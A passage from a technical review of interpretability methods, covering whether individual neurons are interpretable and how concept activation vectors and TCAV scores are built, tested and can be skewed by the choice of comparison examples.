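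In an earlier experiment on the same type of network, neurons were easier to match to concepts than arbitrary combinations of neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This doesn't contradict the results of Dey and colleagues, because principal components are not random mixtures.

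The case for neurons became stronger in late 2026. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped popularise the cat-and-car neuron, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He also retrained the network with modern changes to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of the new network's.

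For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The figures are preliminary, and he warns that they depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as offshoots of the same job.

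In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons do to the output instead of what activates them. In a language model, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

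| Study | Network | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | AlexNet | Variation captured, loss of accuracy, and whether people could see an order | Principal components did better than neurons |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B and retrained versions of GoogLeNet | Whether the inputs that activate a neuron belong together | About 90% of neuron halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job |
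| Shone and Dunlap | Language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Whether a neuron adds unrelated concepts at the same time | About 1% or fewer of the cases do |

These findings mostly don't conflict. Dey and colleagues limit their advice against using neurons to networks like AlexNet, and Cammarata also found the late layers of an old network hard to interpret. He attributes this to that network's architecture, which might explain the poor results for AlexNet's fully connected layers, but not for its second convolutional layer. The studies used different networks and different tests, so we can't tell from them whether principal components would also work better than neurons in a modern language model.

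Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated topics, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output is the same for both. The 1% figure therefore supports the view that a neuron's effect is usually easy to describe, though it doesn't show that the neuron's inputs are related.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both sides could be right about different parts of a language model. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not in the feed-forward neurons, where overlapping concepts would interfere with each other too much.

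Other researchers are more sceptical of Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Even if individual neurons are readable, a prediction that depends on too many of them is not. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold.

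With a short list of important neurons, it matters less whether every neuron responds to only one kind of input. A neuron's description only has to fit the predictions being explained, so it makes sense to choose examples by how much the neuron contributed to the prediction, and to include some with moderate activations. If the examples fall into unrelated groups, *PURE* (2024) provides a method for splitting a neuron in an image network into several features according to which earlier neurons activate it.

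Neurons with good descriptions can also be used to detect harmful text without extra training, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

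## Building a concept activation vector

Kim and colleagues start from a concept, such as stripes, and look for a direction in a layer's activations that represents it, whereas the methods in the previous section start from a neuron and look for a concept that describes it. The direction, called a concept activation vector, can involve every neuron in the layer, so no single neuron has to be interpretable. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data.

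### From example pictures to a direction

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a comparison set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. In a convolutional layer, put the values for all channels and positions into one long list.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights, one per neuron, and rescale the list to length 1.

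The classifier decides that a picture shows the concept if the weighted sum of its activations a, plus a constant, is above zero:

$$w\cdot a+b>0,\qquad v=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If we treat each picture's activations as a point, the points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weights w point at right angles to this boundary, towards the concept pictures, and v is the concept activation vector.

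For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected just 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. That was enough to find that arms mattered more to the prediction than the other concepts they tried. This finding fits an earlier synthetic image of a dumbbell, which included an arm holding it.

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors. To distinguish them, the user can replace the random pictures with pictures of the other concept, which gives a relative vector. For stripes, Kim and colleagues used dots and meshes as the comparison set. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of concepts, also takes its comparison pictures from other concepts. With a relative vector, the user tests a narrower question, such as whether the class depends on stripes rather than dots.

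To check their vectors, Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures of CEOs showed suits. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. Sorting can therefore also reveal biases in the example pictures.

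### What the classifier's accuracy shows

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. The usual check is the classifier's accuracy on pictures it wasn't trained on. Accuracy on the training pictures is useless because a layer usually has far more neurons than the user has pictures. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts in ResNet-50, using 50 pictures of each concept and 50 others, and every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly.

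Accuracy on new pictures also gives a rough idea of where in the network a concept becomes available. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high in every layer for colours, but rose towards the later layers for people and objects. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) followed texture concepts while they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Accuracy on the concepts and the network's own accuracy both jumped each time they lowered the learning rate. When they ranked the concepts by accuracy over all of training, "wave" came first in the first block of layers but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

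However, high accuracy doesn't show that the vector represents the intended concept. For example, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier for "horse" and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses, so its training data contained no horses at all. Across all 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way still recognised the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normal classifiers and 50% for guessing.

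The two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting. Much of what the normal classifiers detect is therefore probably the concept's surroundings. Checking their false positives can help identify those surroundings. If a "horse" classifier's false positives are mostly pictures of fields and fences, its vector partly represents them.

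Even a vector that detects the right concept may be irrelevant to the prediction. Lee and colleagues note that this objection applies to any classifier trained on a network's activations, because the network may not use the information that the classifier finds.

### How a good classifier can give the wrong sign

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Stripes add (1, 0) to the activations, and bright light, which is unrelated to stripes, adds (1, 1). Half the pictures in each set have bright light.

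| Picture | Set | Activations | First neuron | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Comparison | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bright light | Comparison | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes | Concept | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes and bright light | Concept | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The first neuron alone can't separate the sets, because its value is 1 for both bright light and stripes. Subtracting the second neuron's value cancels out the light and separates the sets perfectly. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that finds the widest gap between two sets, therefore gives the direction (1, −1). The difference between the sets' average activations is (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0), which is the true effect of stripes.

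Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the two neurons is (1, 2). To get the conceptual sensitivity, we multiply the gradient by the vector, neuron by neuron, and add up the products. The difference of means gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, which is correct, since stripes raise the logit. The classifier's direction gives 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, or −0.71 after rescaling the vector to length 1, so the user would wrongly conclude that stripes count against "zebra". The classifier's negative weight on the second neuron cancels out the light, but the sensitivity calculation uses it as if stripes lowered that neuron's activation.

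Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) described this problem in *Navigating Neural Space* and tested how common it is in real networks. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the parts of computer-drawn birds. Because they had each picture with and without the concept, they could measure the true direction as the change in activations between the two versions. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three kinds of picture, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector, although the SVM separated the pictures better, as in the example.

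Pahde and colleagues also tried to make networks ignore the timestamp by training them further with a penalty on sensitivity to its vector. In VGG16, the share of the attribution that fell on the timestamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to 0.55 with the SVM. In ResNet-18, all the methods left the share almost unchanged, at 0.28 or 0.29, down from 0.30, so a better direction doesn't guarantee a better correction. They still recommend classifiers for deciding whether a picture contains a concept.

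### Four formulas, mostly one direction

PatternCAV, the method that Pahde and colleagues propose, reverses the classifier's task. Instead of predicting the label (concept or comparison) from the activations, it predicts each neuron's activation from the label. With two labels, the result is simply the difference of means. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the pictures instead of the average of the comparison set:

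$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{comparison}},\qquad v_{\text{fast}}=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{all}}$$

In the example, the average of all four pictures is (1, 0.5), so FastCAV gives (0.5, 0). Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues proved in *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) that the FastCAV vector is exactly half the PatternCAV vector when the two sets are the same size. With unequal sets, the factor is different but the direction is the same. The two methods are therefore equivalent when their vectors are scaled to length 1, as they normally are.

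Schnoor and colleagues also proved that ridge regression approaches this direction as its penalty grows. Ridge regression predicts the labels +1 and −1 from the activations by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. In the example, its direction is (1, −1/(1 + λ)).

| Penalty λ | Direction | Sensitivity with gradient (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | −1 |
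| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0 |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | 0.8 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 1 |

The setting for the penalty can therefore decide whether a concept seems to support a class or oppose it.

FastCAV would also match an SVM if the activations in both sets were normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and if nearly every picture helped determine the SVM's boundary. The first condition fails in the example, where bright light spreads the points along (1, 1), but the second is realistic in large layers.

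Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two methods on eight image networks, using 60 pictures of each concept and 30 different sets of 60 random pictures. The last two columns show the average similarity among the 30 vectors for the same concept.

| Network | Seconds per vector, FastCAV | Seconds per vector, SVM | Accuracy, FastCAV | Accuracy, SVM | Similarity, FastCAV | Similarity, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
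| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 44.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 135.4 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 5.5 | 269.6 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 | 50.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 6.1 | 301.6 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The FastCAV paper reports an average speed-up of 46.4 times over the SVM, with a maximum of 63.6 times. For an eighth network, RegNetY, the SVM calculations would have taken more than four days. FastCAV matched or slightly exceeded the SVM's accuracy in every network except ConvNeXt-XXL. The paper recommends at least 60 pictures per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for "dumbbell".

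The vectors from the two methods had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, which need not contradict Pahde and colleagues. This is a very close match among hundreds of thousands of neurons, where two random directions would have a similarity near 0, but it still leaves an angle of about 26 to 37 degrees. In the two-neuron example, an angle of 45 degrees was enough to reverse the sign. Whether a smaller angle matters depends on the gradient, and the sign is most likely to change when the concept's influence is weak.

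The difference of means is a good default for measuring sensitivity, because it is fast and doesn't require choosing a regularization penalty. However, it is affected by any unrelated factor that is more common in one set of examples than the other.

### Variation with the random examples

Each new set of random pictures gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured this variation by adding up the variances of the vector's entries. They proved that this total shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many examples reduces it to about a tenth. Their experiments with images, text, tables and image-text models showed the same trend for every type of vector they tried. For a given amount of computation, vectors calculated as a difference of means varied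 least.

Their result treats the concept pictures as fixed. If these are also a sample, they add variation that more random pictures can't remove. Schnoor and colleagues show that the variance of the difference of means is the variance of the random pictures' activations divided by the number of random pictures, plus the variance of the concept pictures' activations divided by the number of concept pictures. With a variance of 1 in both sets and 50 pictures in each, this gives 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Increasing the random pictures to 5,000 only lowers it to about 0.02. A user with few concept pictures should therefore also try leaving some of them out to see how much the vector changes.

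Lee and colleagues report that researchers who classify abusive language have avoided random examples by averaging only the positive ones. This makes the vector repeatable, but the vector also includes whatever all inputs have in common. In the two-neuron example, this method gives (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

A stable vector doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score, the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stops falling as N grows, and they advise averaging the scores from several vectors, each with its own modest random set. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against dividing the examples because it makes each vector less precise. They would use all the examples for one vector and count each picture with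 a sensitivity near zero as about half a positive.

### Concepts that share a direction

Concepts that often occur together tend to have similar vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this with photographs of celebrities' faces in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both are common in pictures of men. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were also similar to each other. A network that appears sensitive to "necktie" may therefore be responding to beards.

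Nicolson and colleagues studied how associations between concepts affect their vectors, using artificial pictures in which they controlled which colours and shapes occurred together. When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" weren't similar. They became slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and nearly the same when every triangle was also red. Concepts that exclude each other had opposing vectors, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

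In the version where only triangles could be red, the class "striped triangles" seemed sensitive to red, although its definition doesn't mention colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures of that class, which shows that it didn't need red. Nicolson and colleagues think it is therefore unlikely to have used red. But red guaranteed a triangle in these pictures, so the network could have used it as extra evidence without making mistakes, and the test can't show whether it did.

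A user can check for entangled concepts by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors and comparing the results with what they expect. For skin lesions, the vectors for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should point in roughly opposite directions. If two vectors are too similar, the best remedy is to collect pictures that show one concept without the other.

Erogullari and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no new pictures. They train all the vectors together with a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles. In their tests, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and still detected their concepts nearly as well. But if the penalty is too strong, the vectors become arbitrary perpendicular directions that no longer represent concepts. The penalty can also hide a real connection, because it may be useful for a network to represent "sky" and "blue"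 in similar ways.

### Disagreement between layers

The earlier examples of stripes in ResNet-50 showed that a concept's measured influence can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues also explain why this is hard to avoid. Two vectors are consistent if adding the first to an early layer always has the same effect as adding the second to a later one. This is possible if the calculation between the layers is linear, but not in general if it is nonlinear. Suppose the later layer computes ReLU(a − 1), and we add 1 to a. The later activation stays at 0 if a was 0 but rises from 1 to 2 if a was 2, so no single vector in the later layer can match both changes.

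For stripes near the end of ResNet-50, the mismatch between two layers was smaller than for random vectors, but optimising the second vector to match the first did not eliminate it. In the network for coloured shapes, "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although the classifiers at every layer were more than 93% accurate. High accuracy at both layers therefore doesn't resolve a conflict between their results, and the only check is to repeat the test at several layers.

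### Position in the picture

In a convolutional layer, the vector has a separate entry for each channel at each position. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the entries for the right may be close to zero, and the test will hardly detect stripes there. Nicolson and colleagues show this by mapping the length of the vector's part at each position. The average map was even when the concept appeared in varied places in the example pictures, and lopsided when it was always on one side.

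A vector tied to a position can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and built separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. The class was sensitive to the left vector, but results for the right vector often didn't differ from those for random vectors. Users who want a general vector can vary the concept's position in the examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers designed to ignore shifts in position generally gave vectors closer to the intended concept.

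Transformers have tokens instead of grid positions, and most of the tokens that belong to a concept carry only a weak signal. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by the dot product of its activations and the concept vector. For materials and objects in one photograph collection, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's region scored higher than 98% of the tokens from pictures without the concept, even at the best layer. In a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the region with the dog scored fairly high for "person" as well as for "animal".

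But most pictures that contained a concept had at least one token with a very high score, so Goldberg and colleagues used only the highest scores to decide whether a concept was present. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a method finds with the share of its detections that are right.

| Dataset | Average over all tokens | Asking the model | Strongest tokens only |
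|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Detection got worse when it included more than the top 5% to 10% of scores inside the concept's region. Goldberg and colleagues explain this with attention heads that both read a concept's direction and write to it. They prove that such heads can widen the gaps between high scores faster than the gaps between ordinary ones, until the high scores become relatively equal again after enough layers.

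These results concern how well a concept can be detected, not its influence on the output, and weak activations may still affect a prediction. But when a vector's average score looks noisy, the results are a reason to examine its highest-scoring tokens before rejecting it.

### Manipulating the comparison set

A dishonest user can choose the comparison pictures to get a particular result. In the two-neuron example, suppose every comparison picture has bright light. Their average is then (1, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5), and the difference of means becomes (0.5, −0.5). With the same gradient of (1, 2), the sensitivity is −0.5 instead of 1. The network and the pictures of stripes haven't changed, and all the comparison pictures are real pictures without stripes.

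Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated a stronger attack on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs. They chose a sign for the sensitivity of each of three classes, then optimised the vector until most of the pictures gave that sign. Two different choices of signs produced clearly different results for the same network. This is a worst case because the attack works directly on the hidden layer's activations, and someone who had to supply real pictures would have less freedom.

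The same problem can arise by accident. When Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for features of skin lesions, classifiers that used random lesion pictures as the comparison set were only 50% to 65% accurate. They therefore also used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, and found that the choice of comparison set could change a vector's meaning substantially. Anyone who publishes a result should also publish the comparison pictures and repeat the test with a second set from another source. If the result changes sign, it depends on the comparison pictures as much as on the concept.

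## Testing whether a concept influences a prediction

Kim and colleagues test whether a concept influences a prediction by measuring how a class's logit changes when a layer's activations move along the concept's vector. They call this method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let a be the layer's activations for picture x, v the concept activation vector, and g_c the part of the network that turns the activations into the logit for class c. The conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v:

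$$S_c(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{g_c(a+\varepsilon v)-g_c(a)}{\varepsilon}=\nabla g_c(a)\cdot v$$

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A step of 0.1 along the vector therefore raises the logit by about 0.04.

The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_c=\frac{\text{number of pictures of class } c \text{ with } S_c(x)>0}{\text{number of pictures of class } c}$$

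If 90 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept raises the logit about as often as it lowers it. A score of 0 is ambiguous, because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one.

Scores also tend to become more extreme near the output. In the last hidden layer of the small classifier, the gradient of a logit is the same list of weights for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity and the score can only be 0 or 1. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found that a variant of the score moved steadily away from 0.5 in later layers. A score of 1 in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters more there.

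### The significance test

To filter out scores that come from meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors for the same concept, each against a fresh set of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average of the 500 scores differs from 0.5:

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{s/\sqrt n}$$

T̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and n is the number of runs. A value of t above roughly 2 or below roughly −2 would be significant at the usual 5% level, but Kim and colleagues use a stricter 2.5% level to allow for multiple tests.

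### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. Stripes scored high for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". In one layer, "dotted" also scored high for "zebra", but it failed the significance test. The networks also seemed sensitive to gender and race, although neither was among their classes. "Female" was relevant to "apron", and one race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball".

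These results are plausible, but nobody has independent knowledge of which concepts the two networks use. Kim and colleagues also noticed that the signal for the race concept was stronger closer to the output, though this might partly reflect the general drift of scores towards 0 and 1.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests concept activation vectors on a case with a known answer, using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. Four networks each trained on a version of this dataset with a different share of wrong captions. At a noise level of 30%, for example, each picture had a 30% chance of having its correct caption replaced by a random word. A network could learn to classify the pictures by the image, the caption or both.

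To find out whether a network had learned to use the image or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied on the image. They then built one concept activation vector from the images of each class and another from its captions, with the pixels outside the caption shuffled, and compared the vectors' scores with the networks' accuracies.

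For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, and the image concept had the higher score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the score for the image concept. These results are the paper's best evidence that TCAV tracks what a network uses, but accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth. A network that can recognise a cab from either the image or the caption will stay accurate without captions, even if captions strongly influence its logits when they are present.

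Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person saw maps for one network, made with two methods, including integrated gradients. In each of six tasks, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network.

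People correctly identified the more important concept from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not.

The study is good evidence against relying on saliency maps for this kind of question. It doesn't show that TCAV is easier to understand, because participants never saw a TCAV score. Someone could easily misread a score of 0.9 as meaning that stripes account for 90% of the prediction, and the experiment didn't measure how often people make this mistake.

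The last experiment used a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that threatens sight, from level 0 (none) to level 4. For level 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, the model was sensitive to microaneurysms, as it should be, but also to a sign labelled HMA, which is more common at level 2. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2. After seeing the results, a doctor said she would like to reduce the weight the model gives HMA for level 1.

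A concept test could help an expert trace an error to its source in this way, but this case doesn't prove the connection. A high score for level 1 means that HMA raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would make a level 2 diagnosis less likely. To explain the error, we would need to test the difference between the two logits to see whether HMA raises the level 2 logit more. Kim and colleagues also don't report changing the model to see whether the errors went away.

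### Significant but negligible

The TCAV score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, regardless of their size. Suppose four pictures each have a sensitivity of 0.01 and a fifth has −5. The score is 0.8, which suggests that the concept supports the class, but the average sensitivity is −0.99. Kim and colleagues mention that users could choose a measure that takes size into account.

The t-test has a similar weakness, because repeating the procedure enough times can make a tiny difference significant. If the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1, 20 runs give t = 0.02/(0.1/√20) = 0.9, which is not significant. With 500 runs, t is 4.5, which is highly significant, even though the concept still raises the logit in barely more than half the pictures.

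A meaningless concept can still produce consistent scores. Suppose a user picks 50 random pictures, calls them a concept, and compares them with 500 different sets of random pictures. The 50 pictures stay the same in every run, so whatever they happen to have in common pulls all 500 vectors in a similar direction. The scores will probably average above or below 0.5, and the t-test will count that difference as a real effect.

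Pfau and colleagues looked for such false positives in GoogLeNet by testing concepts against classes they expected to be unrelated, colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect in every layer they tested. They recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the example pictures, trains vectors on the shuffled sets, and counts how many of the resulting vectors score at least as far from 0.5 as the original vector. If 12 of 500 do, the p-value is 12/500 = 0.024.

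The table shows how often each test found an effect of texture on "great white shark", before any correction for testing several concepts and layers. The last column uses their own measure of sensitivity, which takes a larger step along the vector.

| Significance test | With TCAV's sensitivity | With a larger step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
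| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

After correction, the permutation test with the larger step showed no effect for either combination. These rates depend on the assumption that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which Pfau and colleagues couldn't verify. But even if the assumption is wrong in some layers, a test that marks every result as significant doesn't help a user decide which ones to take seriously.

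### Taking a larger step

TCAV uses only the gradient at the current activations, so it misses a concept's influence where the output is locally flat. Robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), the method of Pfau and colleagues, measure the effect of a larger step directly:

$$s_c(x)=p_c(a+\alpha v)-p_c(a)$$

Here p_c is the probability of class c, and α is the length of the step. The result can depend on α. For example, the function 2 − |y − 2| rises until y = 2 and then falls, so a step of 1 from y = 0 changes the output by +1, but a step of 10 changes it by −6. A long step can also produce activations that no real picture would produce.

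To test the method, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope images and trained a network to detect cancer in them, so that the network could use contrast as a clue. They changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. For every pair of images, they checked whether the method correctly identified the image whose prediction was more sensitive to contrast.

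| Layer, from early to late | RCAV: pairs in the right order | TCAV: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

RCAV did better than TCAV in every layer. Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV is no better than chance at explaining individual images, but they base this on the earliest layer, where TCAV did worst. In the other three layers, TCAV was clearly better than chance. Step length mattered little here, with 81% to 94% of pairs in the right order for steps from 0.1 to 100.

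Both methods did worse on clothing pictures in which the researchers blended one texture into another. RCAV ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV 53%, probably because changing a texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures. On a measure of how well a single direction reproduces these changes, textures scored 24% to 44%, depending on the layer, and contrast scored 37% to 84%. A larger step can't solve this, because every method that uses a single vector relies on the concept having roughly the same direction in every picture.

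### α-TCAV

The hard cut-off at zero also makes scores unstable when many sensitivities are close to it. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. In May 2026, Schnoor and colleagues proposed α-TCAV, which replaces this all-or-nothing count with a gradual one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}_c=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_c(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

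The sum runs over the m pictures of the class. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. τ_i is the standard deviation that picture i's sensitivity would have if the user repeatedly rebuilt the vector from new examples. A program calculates τ_i by estimating the vector's variation once and combining it with each picture's gradient. The setting κ controls how sharp the transition is, and a very large κ gives ordinary TCAV.

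In the example with five pictures, suppose τ is 0.1 for all of them and κ is 1. The four small sensitivities now count as Φ(0.1) = 0.54 each and the fifth as 0, so the score drops from 0.8 to 0.43. If the vector is so precise that τ is only 0.001, the four count as almost exactly 1 each, and the score is 0.8 again. α-TCAV therefore accounts for uncertainty about the sign of each sensitivity, but it doesn't measure how strong the concept's influence is.

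Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the examples for one vector and choosing κ according to the purpose:

- With κ = 1, each picture's value is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s separate TCAV runs that divide the examples between them, and its variance is no larger.

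Dividing the examples between several runs, as Wenkmann and Garreau recommend, moves the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when one vector is computed from all the examples. That vector gives the right sign 98% of the time. If the examples are split among ten vectors, each gives the right sign only 74% of the time, so the expected score drops from 0.98 to 0.74.

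For a picture whose true sensitivity is exactly zero, the formulas of Schnoor and colleagues give the following variances.

| Method | Variance of the picture's score |
|---|---|
| TCAV with one vector | 0.25 |
| TCAV averaged over ten vectors | 0.025 |
| α-TCAV matched to ten vectors (κ = 1/3) | 0.016 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |

The matched version reduces the variance by about a third compared with averaging, and needs only one vector. The version with κ = 1 varies more than either. Using more examples doesn't reduce the variance in any row, because τ shrinks at the same rate as the error in the sensitivity. With κ = 1, the value for a truly neutral picture is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over the class may not remove this variation, since all the pictures share the same vector.

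Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and up to 400 examples per vector. The matched version varied least and ordinary TCAV varied most, as the theory predicts. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so users who only need to rank clearly different concepts gain little by switching from ordinary TCAV.

The choice of examples made a bigger difference. The researchers built one reference vector from all the birds with and without an attribute, and another by comparing birds within each species, so that the second would depend less on which species tend to have the attribute. The two vectors could give considerably different shares of positive sensitivities. α-TCAV can't correct a vector that partly represents the species instead of the attribute.

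### Changing the concept in the input

A concept can be present in a layer without affecting the prediction, and the logit can be sensitive to a concept's vector even if changing the concept in a picture has no effect. The concept's presence in the layer, the logit's sensitivity to the vector, and the effect of changing the concept in the picture therefore need separate tests.

| Question | Test |
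|---|---|
| Does the layer contain information about the concept? | Train a classifier on the activations and measure its accuracy on new pictures |
| Is the logit sensitive to the concept's vector? | Move the activations along the vector |
| Does the concept itself affect the output? | Change the concept in the input and keep everything else the same |

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the last of these effects as

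$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid do(C=0)]$$

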